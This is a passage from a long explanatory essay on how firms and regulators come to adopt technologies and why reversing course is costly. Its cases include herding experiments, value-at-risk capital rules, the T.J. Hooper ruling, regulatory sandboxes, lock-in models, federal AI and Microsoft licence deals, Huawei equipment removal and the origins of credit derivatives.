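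*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey. Learning the true adoption rates made firms 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to use robots, but had no significant effect on their plans for AI. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, about half of the firms already expected to adopt AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Cullen and colleagues say that firms may be more careful about copying a technology their peers are still trying out, and that the sample could have missed a modest effect.

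When a firm expected one more percentage point of its competitors to adopt advanced technologies, its own stated likelihood of adopting robots rose by 0.704 percentage points. If firms kept responding to one another at this rate, an initial push that persuaded 1% of them to adopt would eventually lead to adoption by about 3.4%, since 1 / (1 − 0.704) is 3.4. This estimate is rough because the firms reported intentions and the figure for competitors covered AI as well as robots. The effect was no weaker in concentrated markets, so learning probably played some part.

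Menkhoff, in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, followed German firms for a year after telling some of them about AI's documented productivity gains and about adoption in their industry. Firms whose beliefs had shifted were more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption, which is consistent with competitive pressure.

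Together, these experiments are good evidence that the number of adopters influences firms, but the Italian result for AI suggests the effect may not be large everywhere. They are much weaker evidence about why firms copy. None tested whether firms would copy a rival despite their own evidence that a technology was dangerous, which is the most worrying case for a sensitive pilot.

### Copying as efficient learning

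Much copying is sensible. A small bank with no specialists may do better by following a large one than by running a bad test of its own, and an industry in which everyone repeats the same trial wastes money. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of research, conclude that learning from others can combine information efficiently but can also lead to errors.

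The cascade model also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. If one bank tries a program in two branches and another in two hundred, outsiders can learn from the difference, and with a full range of choices, behaviour can converge on the right answer. In *On the Robustness of Herds*, Chari and Kehoe (2002) argue that herds can still form even with this range of choices if investors can also choose when to act.

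Prices can also stop the copying, at least in the stock market. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that every purchase raises the share price, so a later buyer with bad news finds the share too expensive and declines. That decision makes the buyer's private information visible again. Software suppliers don't normally raise their prices every time a customer signs up, so this correction is weaker for a lending program.

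### Why cascades break more easily than adoption

Cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. In the banking example, a bank without an assessment of its own would put the chance that the program is good at 75% after two adoptions, and still at 75% after two thousand. One unfavourable public report, as reliable as a single bank's assessment, lowers this to 57%. A bank whose own assessment is also unfavourable would then put the chance at 36% and decline.

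Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when assessments are right 75% of the time, a line of 1,000 decision-makers ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. Adding an average of one public report of evidence along the line raises this to 86%, and adding ten raises it to 98%.

In the 1940s, a new hybrid maize reached a New Mexico village with 84 growers. It yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later the share was down to 3%, because the villagers thought the hybrid tasted worse. Growers choose seed again every season, so they could easily give up the hybrid.

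Investors can also reverse course together after putting money into a technology, but doing so costs them more. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who watch one another as new technologies arrive. In the model, overly optimistic early information about an unproductive technology leads to a boom and then a bust.

Sunk investment, or money that can't be recovered, makes existing users much slower than newcomers to respond to bad news about a technology. Suppose a lending program costs £50,000 to adopt and is worth £100,000 to a bank if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A newcomer adopts if the chance that the program is good is above 50%. An existing user has already spent £30,000. Continuing would cost the other £20,000, and returning to the old method would cost £10,000. Continuing therefore costs only £10,000 more than quitting,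 so the user should continue if the chance is above 10%.

Starting from 75%, successive unfavourable reports lower the chance to 57%, 36%, 19% and 9%. Two reports stop newcomers from adopting, but existing users leave only after the fourth, because staying until then is the best choice for each of them given what it has already spent. If the whole industry adopts before the evidence arrives, there are no newcomers to stop, so two bad reports change nothing.

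Bandwagon pressure makes leaving even harder. In the example of the ten banks, the tenth would save £9 million by dropping the program but would lose £9.9 million as the only bank without it. Nine of the ten would be better off if all of them dropped it together, but none of the nine would gain by dropping it first.

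## How does a regulator's approval turn a permitted choice into an expected one?

In principle, a company can still decline to copy a rival's pilot. Official actions can make declining steadily harder, and much of this can happen before any law requires the technology.

### A ladder of official acts

| Official act | What it does to a firm that has not adopted |
| --- | --- |
| Silence | Nothing, and adopters carry the legal risk of going first |
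| Guidance | The firm may decline, but its directors will want a reason on file |
| Favourable treatment | The firm pays more than adopters do for the same business |
| Certification | The firm can no longer argue that nobody independent has checked the product |
| Supervisory expectation | The firm has to explain itself to its inspectors |
| Requirement | The firm breaks the law |

If a supervisor publishes guidance that describes automated lending as sound practice, a bank that still relies on loan officers has no duty to follow it. But if that bank has a bad year, its shareholders will ask why the directors ignored the guidance. Directors who followed it can cite the supervisor in their defence. The guidance therefore makes it safer for managers to adopt the same practice as other banks, even if it fails.

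Favourable regulatory treatment makes abstaining more expensive, as when regulators let banks hold less capital against loans hedged with credit derivatives. In the earlier example of ten banks, adoption stopped at the first bank if the second expected to lose £2 million by adopting, because abstaining would cost it only £1.1 million. If the capital saving were worth £1 million to each adopter, abstaining would cost the second bank £2.1 million. It would then adopt, and so would the other eight.

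Certification means that an official body has checked a product against a published standard, as the American government's FedRAMP programme does for cloud services. It saves each buyer from having to test the product, and it steers buyers towards suppliers that can afford to be certified. By the next stage, supervisory expectation, the practice has become a norm. Regulators can skip stages or take them in a different order.

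How much a bank can learn about the technology from a regulator's approval depends on how the regulator evaluated it. A regulator that tested the lending program on loans from the last recession has new evidence to share. If it only asked the first two banks whether they were satisfied, a third bank that treats the approval as a separate opinion is counting their evidence twice.

### How one bank's method entered the rules

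In October 1994, the American bank J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, the method it used internally to measure how much its trading positions could lose. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and free data on about twenty markets. RiskMetrics estimates value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. A portfolio with a one-day value at risk of £10 million at the 99% level should lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

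The simplest calculation assumes that gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The 99% value at risk is then about 2.33 times the standard deviation of the portfolio's daily result. For two holdings with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the portfolio's standard deviation is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If each holding has a standard deviation of £1 million, the value at risk is about £3.3 million when the holdings move independently and about £4.7 million when they move in step. The free data mattered because the calculation needs volatilities and correlations, which a small bank would have struggled to estimate for itself.

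The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the major economies, proposed a standard formula for trading risk in April 1993. Two years later, at the industry's request, it proposed letting banks use their own models instead. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the final terms. A bank had to calculate value at risk every day at the 99% level, for a ten-day period, from at least a year of data. Its capital charge was the previous day's figure or three times the average of the last sixty business days, whichever was higher. A bank with a steady one-day value at risk of £10 million could multiply by the square root of ten to get a ten-day figure of about £32 million, and would then have to hold three times that, about £95 million, in capital.

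J.P. Morgan's part in this is easy to overstate, because the Committee let each bank use its own model and never prescribed J.P. Morgan's. The *RiskGrades Technical Document* (2000), which comes from the business that grew out of RiskMetrics, places the regulators' requirement shortly after RiskMetrics' launch. *Market Hails Morgan Release Of Risk Management System*, in the trade publication FX Markets, reported that observers thought the release suited proposals on risk disclosure that central bankers had just published. Probably the bank and the regulators were already moving in the same direction, and a free public method made it easier for everyone else to follow.

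The 1996 amendment let most of the world's large banks choose between a model and the standard formula, but the Committee made its preference clear by describing simpler methods for options as "stepping stones" to the full use of models. American regulators went further in September 1996. Their final rule (Federal Register, 1996) required any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own value-at-risk model. Compliance became mandatory on 1 January 1998, a little over three years after J.P. Morgan's release.

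### What value at risk leaves out

Value at risk marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins but doesn't measure how bad they are. Suppose two portfolios each lose more than £10 million on one day in a hundred. On those days, one loses £11 million and the other £200 million. Both have the same value at risk, so a rule based on it requires the same capital for both.

In 1996 the Committee listed other weaknesses in the models. Extreme price movements happen more often than a normal distribution implies, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. Models also tended to leave out trading within the day and to simplify the valuation of complex instruments. It added that a short data window could produce a very low measure of risk after a long calm period. The Committee multiplied the banks' figures by three partly to cover these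 faults. Many banks objected, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no multiplier.

In 2007 and 2008, trading losses at most large banks far exceeded the capital that these rules had required. The Committee responded in 2009 by adding a second value-at-risk figure, calculated from a period of severe market stress. In 2016 it adopted a standard that replaced value at risk with expected shortfall as the basis for capital under the models approach. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of outcomes, so unlike value at risk, it distinguishes a portfolio that loses £11 million on its worst days from one that loses £200 million. The Committee now marks the 1996 text as superseded.

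The rule was therefore reversible, but regulators replaced the measure only after twenty years and a financial crisis. The reversal was partial, since banks could still use their own models with a supervisor's permission.

### The tugs without working radios

Courts can make a practice expected even when no regulator has acted. In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, headed north from Virginia, each towing three coal barges. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on that stretch of coast, in good weather. A gale struck the next day off New Jersey, and one barge from each tow sank. Four other tugs had taken shelter at the breakwater, and the three of their captains who testified had all heard radio forecasts of a change in the wind. The radios on the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* belonged to the captains, and neither worked properly.

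No statute required such tugs to have a receiver. The trial record suggests that most tugs had one, though the case is often told as if hardly any did. In the 1931 trial ruling, *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp*, Coxe relied on a captain's testimony that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios, and found their use "almost a universal practice". But many of the sets belonged to the captains. On appeal, in *The Tj Hooper*, Hand (1932) looked at what the owners supplied and found no general custom: "One line alone did it". He still held the tugs unseaworthy, because with working sets they would have received the forecasts and could have taken shelter.

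Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but denied that an industry can set its own standard, because an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Where practice was divided, he thought a court could at least say of those who had considered a device necessary "that they were right, and the others too slack". A court can therefore hold everyone else to the practice of a minority who adopted the device.

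Other courts have found negligence even where the trade wasn't divided. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a court in Washington state held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under forty for glaucoma, although the profession's standard practice didn't require the test at that age. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a guide to later cases citing Hand's ruling, includes a Vermont decision that pairs that ruling with *Helling*.

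Hand's reasoning depended on the fact that a receiver cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and gave a tug warnings it could get in no other way. That reasoning applies much less well to a lending program with an unknown fault. Even so, a firm's lawyers may worry more about declining a technology than about adopting it. If the firm declines and has an accident that the technology would have prevented, the injured party has a clear complaint. A delayed fault in a technology the firm has adopted gives nobody a complaint until it appears, and by then the firm can show that its whole industry made the same choice. Official guidance strengthens that defence, since courts can treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would do.

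The captains of the four tugs that sheltered also did not act entirely independently. Two of them testified that seeing other tugs head for the breakwater had influenced them. Hand acknowledged this but still treated their conduct as the opinion of impartial experts. The captains had also heard the forecasts, so their example was sound. In an information cascade, however, a court that treated adoption as evidence of good practice would be relying on firms that had ignored their own doubts.

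### What a place in a sandbox does for a firm

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm may offer a new product to real customers under relaxed or specially written rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one for financial technology in 2015. By 2021 there were 73 in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*). Sandboxes offer a rare chance to measure the effect of official approval, because firms that get in can be compared with similar firms that don't.

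*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) gives the most favourable estimate. It compares British firms before and after admission to the regulator's sandbox, using similar firms as controls. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also significantly more likely to survive. The survival finding is more informative than the count in eMarketer's *More than one-fifth of fintechs in the UK regulator's sandbox have collapsed*, which reports that 22% of participants had closed but has no comparison group.

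Unlike Cornelli and colleagues, Hellmann and colleagues found no clear evidence that entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. They matched each of 38 sandbox firms with a firm of the same age and industry. Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%. But the sandbox firms' own rate was 19.6% before admission and 16.2% afterwards, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On this evidence, the regulator mostly selected firms that were already stronger. With only 38 matched pairs, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and it controlled for firms' characteristics differently from Cornelli and colleagues.

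If admission does help firms, part of the benefit seems to be help with the rules, since the working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), reports smaller gains for firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law. It also reports larger gains for small, young firms, and more first-time and foreign investors after entry. These results fit a firm that investors now trust more, and *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) points out that the study did not rule out that admission served as a "stamp of approval". Investors who treat admission as proof of safety may be mistaken, since the firm has only just begun the trial.

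Hellmann and colleagues found that when a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after four quarters. They suggest that outsiders learn what the regulator will accept. For example, once the regulator had agreed that the first regulated crowdfunding platform could let investors certify themselves through online tutorials and quizzes, later platforms could expect to use the same arrangement. The regulator may also have admitted firms from industries that were about to grow, so the study doesn't prove that admission caused the increase. But if it did, one supervised trial can encourage imitation before anyone knows its results.

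### What sandboxes reveal about harm to customers

Allen reviews ten years of regulatory sandboxes and finds that the research measures funding and patents but reveals almost nothing about customers. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, and regulators choose among them, often without clear published criteria. A regulator therefore learns little about companies that already comply with the ordinary rules, or about those that claim the rules don't apply to them.

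One of the few sets of figures on harm comes from Utah, which lets companies and charities offer legal services under relaxed rules. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reports eleven complaints by June 2022, six of them about possible harm, or one potentially harmful case for every 3,892 services. LawNext's *comprehensive study of regulatory reform finds it is driving substantial innovation* (2022) reports that complaints were not substantially more common than for lawyers.

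These numbers cover more than 23,000 services, so they are good evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but weaker evidence about mistakes that clients can't recognise. Someone who can't tell that their will is badly drafted has no reason to complain, and the heirs may not discover the error for decades.

Canadian regulators had more mixed results with cryptocurrency trading platforms. *Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025) finds that they reduced the most serious danger, that managers would steal or lose clients' assets. They tended to act on other risks only when they could draw an analogy with ordinary securities trading, or after the harm had become public. Safety regulators had the same difficulty with unfamiliar harms in the forty years described earlier.

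### Why approval is hard to withdraw

Sarro found 19 Canadian platforms still operating under individual waivers long after they had nominally left the sandbox, when firms are supposed to follow the ordinary rules. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. In 2023 and 2024, regulators also tolerated trading in stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a steady price, despite public statements that the terms seemed to forbid it. Waivers for other businesses have also lasted. The CSA, the umbrella body for Canada's securities regulators, lists a 2016 decision for the investment platform AngelList that it amended in 2018, 2019 and 2023.

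The regulators had the legal power to stop the crypto platforms, but Sarro, quoted by Allen, explains that using it might have undermined their efforts to appear friendly to innovation. Countries compete for new firms, so a regulator that revokes a waiver risks its reputation abroad as well as at home.

A regulator that admits a firm becomes partly responsible for the firm's success. Allen describes how this can turn officials into "cheerleaders" who are reluctant to share bad news, even with other regulators. They may also depend on the firm for most of their information, particularly when the technology is complicated, and can come to share its view of the risks without being corrupt. To withdraw approval, they then have to gather evidence against their own judgement.

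Officials also tend to face a higher standard of proof after approval. They can justify a trial by saying that a product might help people, but to end an established practice they have to show that it does harm, over the objections of firms that invested in good faith. They usually can't show this until the missing evidence has been gathered.

### What early approval can buy

A regulator that waits for complete evidence gives up the chance to influence a technology while it is still easy to change. The Canadian platforms accepted conditions because broad securities rules would otherwise have barred much of their business, and those conditions better protected clients' assets. The 1996 Basel amendment likewise required banks that wanted to use models to meet risk-management standards and compare their forecasts with actual results. Poor forecasts could raise the multiplier above three. Without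 the amendment, banks would probably have used similar models internally with fewer checks.

A regulator that refuses to engage can also leave people using a technology without supervision. If a bank supervisor refused to discuss lending programs, loan officers might consult them privately and record the decisions as their own. No one knows how often this happens, because hidden use leaves few records. A similar problem arose on the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose*, though through an employer's neglect rather than a regulator's. The owner neither supplied nor supervised the radios, so the captains brought their own. One was home-made, and neither set received the forecast.

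Regulators can often give advice without relaxing any rules. Allen cites a 2019 report by the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators could resolve most questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would need. An office that answers firms' questions costs less than a sandbox and gives investors less reason to infer that a product is safe. To learn how real customers will use the product, however, a regulator needs a trial, preferably one whose permission expires unless the results justify renewing it.

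## Why is it so costly to go back?

An adopter that loses confidence in a technology needs an alternative and the money to switch. Both can become harder to find as the technology spreads. As more organisations adopt the leading technology, it becomes more attractive to newcomers, and leaving becomes more expensive for an adopter as it uses the technology.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

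The economist Brian Arthur published the standard model of the pull on newcomers in 1989. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version, already contains the main results. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time, choose once and keep what they chose. Half of them are of type R and prefer A, while the other half are of type S and prefer B. Each earlier adopter makes a technology more valuable, for instance because experience improves its design. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters so far, the payoffs are:

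| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type R (prefers A) | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| Type S (prefers B) | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

The letters a and b stand for what each technology is worth to that type before anyone has adopted it, and r and s for the gain from each earlier adopter. A type S adopter gives up its own preference and joins A when A's payoff is higher, which happens when

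n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s

Suppose A and B are rival lending programs. A type S bank values A at 40 and B at 50, and each earlier adopter of a program adds 0.5 to its value. The bank is therefore indifferent when A leads by 10 / 0.5 = 20 users. If A has 30 users and B has 9, A is worth 55 to the bank and B is worth 54.5, so it buys A. Type R banks buy A anyway, so every later bank also chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

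*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats one program's lead over the other as a random walk that moves one step up or down depending on which type of adopter arrives next. If type R banks prefer their program as strongly as the other banks prefer its rival, one program captures all newcomers after about 400 adoptions on average. This takes only about 110 if each earlier adopter adds 1 instead of 0.5 to a program's value for the next. With the original 0.5, a supplier that gives its program to the first ten banks wins the market about three times in four, even though half of all banks prefer its rival.

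Small subsidies can't undo A's lead. When A leads by 100, a type S bank prefers it by 40, so B's supplier would have to pay each newcomer more than 40 to choose B. Arthur points out that a subsidy large enough to work would move the whole market to B and drive out A instead.

These results depend on the benefits of experience continuing to grow. If they level off, Arthur notes, both technologies can share the market. Adopters in the model also can't change their choice later, so it explains why newcomers join the leader but not why existing users stay.

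### The keyboard and its critics

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. By Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his typewriter's bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, so other manufacturers copied it. August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard was reportedly much faster but never caught on. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that competition "drove the industry prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". He also repeated a claim that typists who switched to Dvorak's layout recovered the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

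If retraining typists on another keyboard paid for itself within a fortnight, any employer could have profited from doing it, so it is hard to see why they all stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call the QWERTY case highly problematic. They also argue that economists use "path dependence", the influence of early choices on later ones, to describe three different situations.

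In first-degree path dependence, an early choice is costly to leave but does no harm, as when a factory picks one of two equally good power systems. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but the people who made it couldn't have known it would. Only third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. People could have taken a better course, either at the time or later, and knew enough to do so, but didn't.

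Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare, because anyone who knows of a better technology can usually profit from that knowledge. The technology's owner can subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis also question whether early leads are decisive. Sony's Betamax had the American home video recorder market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record for longer, outsold it within months of its American launch in 1977.

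Their argument works best when buyers can see which product is better, as they could when comparing recording times. It is weaker for hidden faults, because nobody can profit from avoiding a fault that nobody knows about, and for harm to outsiders, because a supplier can't charge its customers for protecting other people.

To claim that an industry is harmfully entrenched, a critic has to show the third degree of path dependence by naming a better course that people had reason to take. If nobody could have known about the fault, the industry was unlucky, and if leaving now would cost more than it would gain, staying is the right choice. The invented banks could have known that a trial during economic growth did not test their programs in a recession, even if they could not have known which borrowers the programs would misjudge. Buying the program may have been reasonable, but dismissing all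 the loan officers was an avoidable error if keeping some of them would have cost little compared with the possible losses.

The ten banks that adopted the program under pressure from one another may be another such case, since nine of them would gain if all ten dropped it together. Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether anyone could arrange that for less than it would be worth, and a supervisor with the power to order it probably could.

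### When it pays to leave

A switching cost is everything an adopter must spend or lose to change supplier or return to the old method. An existing user should leave only if the gain from leaving, discounted to its value today, exceeds that cost. If leaving brings a gain of G a year for T years, the interest rate is i and the switching cost is C, the condition is

G × (1 − (1 + i)⁻ᵀ) / i > C

Suppose new evidence shows that in a recession the lending program would lose a bank £30 million more than loan officers would. If one year in ten brings a recession, going back to loan officers would avoid an average of £3 million a year in losses. The officers cost £1 million a year more than the program, so the net gain is £2 million a year. Over five years at 8% interest, that gain is worth about £8 million today. If rebuilding the lending department costs £10 million, the bank should keep a program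 it knows is worse. If it had kept half its officers and could go back for £4 million, it should do so.

The bank's best choice may still be bad for others. If the program also costs sound businesses £1 million a year in refused loans, the total gain from going back is £3 million a year, worth about £12 million today. That exceeds the £10 million cost of going back, but the bank counts only its own £8 million gain, so it keeps the program. The rule also leaves out the value of waiting for better evidence, which can justify postponing a switch even when the expected gain exceeds the cost.

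The £10 million covers moving the bank's loan records into a form that another system can read, rewriting the accounting and fraud systems connected to the program, and retraining staff, who will work more slowly while they learn. These costs usually grow with use, because every year adds records and connections.

Lost skills and dismantled fallbacks matter most when a bank wants to return to its old method. A bank that gives up automated lending has to replace the loan officers it dismissed, which it wouldn't need to do if it were only switching to another supplier's program. It may also have closed the offices where they worked and stopped collecting the information they relied on.

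A bank that leaves a contract early may owe the rest of its fee, but it owes nothing once the contract expires. The cheapest time to leave is therefore often just before renewal, when the supplier also has the most reason to offer a discount for signing again.

A customer is in vendor lock-in when switching costs keep it with a supplier it would otherwise leave. A low switching rate, like the one among cloud customers, doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay.

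### How free trials create dependence

A free trial can lead a customer to buy a product it had refused, even if its opinion of the product hasn't improved. Suppose a government agency declines a security upgrade because it would cost $10 million and be worth only $8 million over the upgrade's lifetime. The supplier then offers the first year free, and the agency accepts and removes its old tools, which would cost $3 million to reinstall. When the year ends, the agency would lose about $2 million by keeping the upgrade and $3 million by going back, so it pays for the upgrade. The agency would have done better to refuse the trial unless the free year was worth more than $2 million.

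In 2024, the American investigative news organisation ProPublica reported on a free upgrade that it says worked this way. In 2021, after Russian hackers had used a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal data from federal agencies, President Biden asked technology companies to help improve the government's security. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services. It also gave federal customers up to a year's free use of the security features in its most expensive licence, the G5. The G5's retail price was nearly 60% higher than that of the G3, the licence many federal employees used. Microsoft had tried for years to sell agencies the upgrade, but they objected to the price and already had similar tools from other suppliers.

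An earlier free trial of a single auditing tool had attracted fewer users than Microsoft wanted. This time the company sent consultants into the agencies to install the products and train employees. Former salespeople told ProPublica that this would make the upgrades "sticky". They also said they had advised agencies to save money by dropping competitors' products, which would have left those agencies without a fallback. The salespeople said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military services, began paying for the G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023.

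Microsoft disputes this interpretation. Steve Faehl, the security leader for its federal business, told ProPublica that the company's "sole goal" was to support an urgent government request for better protection against state-backed attackers. He said agencies had no obligation to buy the licences and could use other suppliers. They kept the upgrades, he said, because the products performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several suppliers and that the upgrade was crucial to its security goals.

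Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name, Karan Sondhi, now works for a competitor. The renewals fit both accounts. Agencies that had resisted the price for years agreed to pay it after a free year, as the numerical example predicts, but the hacking had also given them a new reason to want the product. Agencies that tried the upgrade while keeping their old tools running would provide better evidence, since they could have dropped it at little expense.

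ProPublica later compared Microsoft's offer with the government's cheap AI deals of 2025. That August, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced that agencies could buy OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025) and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. A deal for xAI's Grok cost 42 cents. By September 2026, GSA estimated that its AI agreements had expanded access to roughly 3.5 million federal employees.

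In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman worries that employees build their work around a tool and then find it painful to switch. This habit concerns her more than technical lock-in to one product, which she thinks the deals may not create. She thinks agencies had the most bargaining power before the low prices ended. Employees might also keep using the tools after an agency withdraws them. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not approved.

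GSA justifies the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchasing process. Its new agreement with OpenAI, due to take effect on 1 October 2026, replaced the $1 price with a 50% discount on usage. The agreement has no minimum order or spending commitment, so an agency can leave without breaking a contract. GSA's price list, *Buy SI*, updated on 25 November 2026, also includes a 40% discount on the use of Anthropic's Claude until January 2029. Google's price stays at 47 cents until February 2027, and xAI's at 42 cents until March.

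An agency that can choose among several suppliers is in a stronger position than one that has removed every alternative to Microsoft's tools. But competition among AI suppliers only makes it easier to switch suppliers. If employees forget how to do the work without AI, or if the agency gives their posts to other departments, returning to the old method becomes more expensive whichever supplier it uses. Usage-based pricing had been in place for only a few weeks by late November, too short a time to show how agencies will respond to it.

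### What it cost to remove Huawei and ZTE

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019 ordered the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of equipment that posed a national security risk. Most of the equipment targeted was made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. It did not spread through a pilot, but the programme provides a rare public measure of what it costs an industry to undo an adopted technology.

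The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, according to the commission's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026) reports that the commission could at first allocate only about 39.5% of each approved cost. Many carriers started work but could not finish it. In December 2024, Congress authorised the commission to borrow the remaining $3.08 billion, which it did in March 2025. This fully funded the approved estimates of carriers with two million or fewer customers, most of which had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

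By 15 June 2026, five and a half years after Congress first provided money, carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of these 126 applications, or 42%. The original shortage of money explains much, but not all, of the delay, because most of the work remained unfinished a year after full funding arrived. In the latest round of updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% in the previous report to Congress. About 15% reported labour shortages, 15% bad weather, and 11% problems with permits or site access.

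Some carriers attributed their higher costs to greater competition for equipment and services. When a whole industry reverses at once, its members can therefore pay more in total than if each had reversed separately. One bank that wants to rehire loan officers can recruit them from its rivals, but if every bank wants them in the same year, there won't be enough.

A carrier that removes a security risk on its own pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. Few small carriers would have replaced working equipment on those terms without an order and a subsidy. Reversal was always technically possible, but it was too costly for the carriers to do alone.

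The commission gave most of the unfinished carriers more time. In May 2026 it granted 26 extensions of up to six months and said it did not plan to issue more (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*). In June it granted four more, again saying it expected no further ones for those carriers (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). On 3 September it conditionally approved another four (FCC, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests*, 2026). Level 3 Communications, which received funding for only 29.79% of its approved costs, has until 27 May 2027.

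The final cost is still unknown. By 29 May 2026 the commission had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, or 30% of the original estimates. It repaid the $3.08 billion loan that September, after an auction of radio spectrum raised $3.572 billion. Carriers also have to prove that they have disposed of the old equipment. A broadband provider serving Utah could not confirm that it had destroyed its equipment properly and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

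## How did credit derivatives spread before their risks were understood?

A credit derivative lets a lender pass on the risk that a borrower won't repay, without selling the loan. Hardly any existed in the early 1990s. By the end of 2007, outstanding contracts had a combined face value of about $60 trillion. Within a year, the American government had to rescue AIG, an insurer that had sold credit derivatives on mortgage securities.

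### The contract and the first official warning

The most common credit derivative is the credit default swap. The protection buyer pays the protection seller a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. Suppose a bank has lent an airline £100 million and pays £1 million a year for protection on the whole loan. If the airline goes bankrupt and its lenders recover 40% of their money, the seller pays the bank the other £60 million. The loan stays on the bank's books, and the airline does not have to know about the contract.

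Writing in the trade publication IFR, Christopher Whittall traces the idea of credit derivatives to the late 1980s, when a large lender asked the American bank Bankers Trust to help it keep a huge loan to an important customer while passing on part of the risk. That deal never happened, but Bankers Trust soon arranged others. In 1994, a group of J.P. Morgan bankers met in Boca Raton, Florida, to discuss how derivatives could help manage the bank's own credit risk.

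In August 1996, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued its first guidance on credit derivatives, which it called "new and largely untested" (*Credit Derivatives*, 1996). Banks still made little use of them, but many were considering them. The risk was hard to measure because there were no historical data on defaults or on how often defaults happened together. The OCC added that sellers would seldom have to pay, but that the payments could be large.

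The missing data on correlation mattered even for a single swap. A bank that buys protection loses money only if both the borrower and the seller fail. If each has a 1% chance of failing and the two failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000. If the seller also fails in half the cases in which the borrower does, the chance is one in 200. The OCC therefore advised banks to choose sellers whose fortunes had little connection with the borrower's. Its guidance explained how to use the products carefully but gave banks no reason to avoid them. It also listed benefits, such as reducing a bank's dependence on a few large borrowers.

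### Bistro

Under the international capital rules of the time, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of its loans to companies. J.P. Morgan's loans to some of the strongest companies in America earned little interest, yet they tied up as much capital as loans of the same size to weak companies. According to Euromoney's *How the structured credit revolution started*, Bill Demchak took control of the bank's lending portfolio in 1997 and asked two colleagues, Blythe Masters and Andrew Feldstein, to find a way to release some of that capital.

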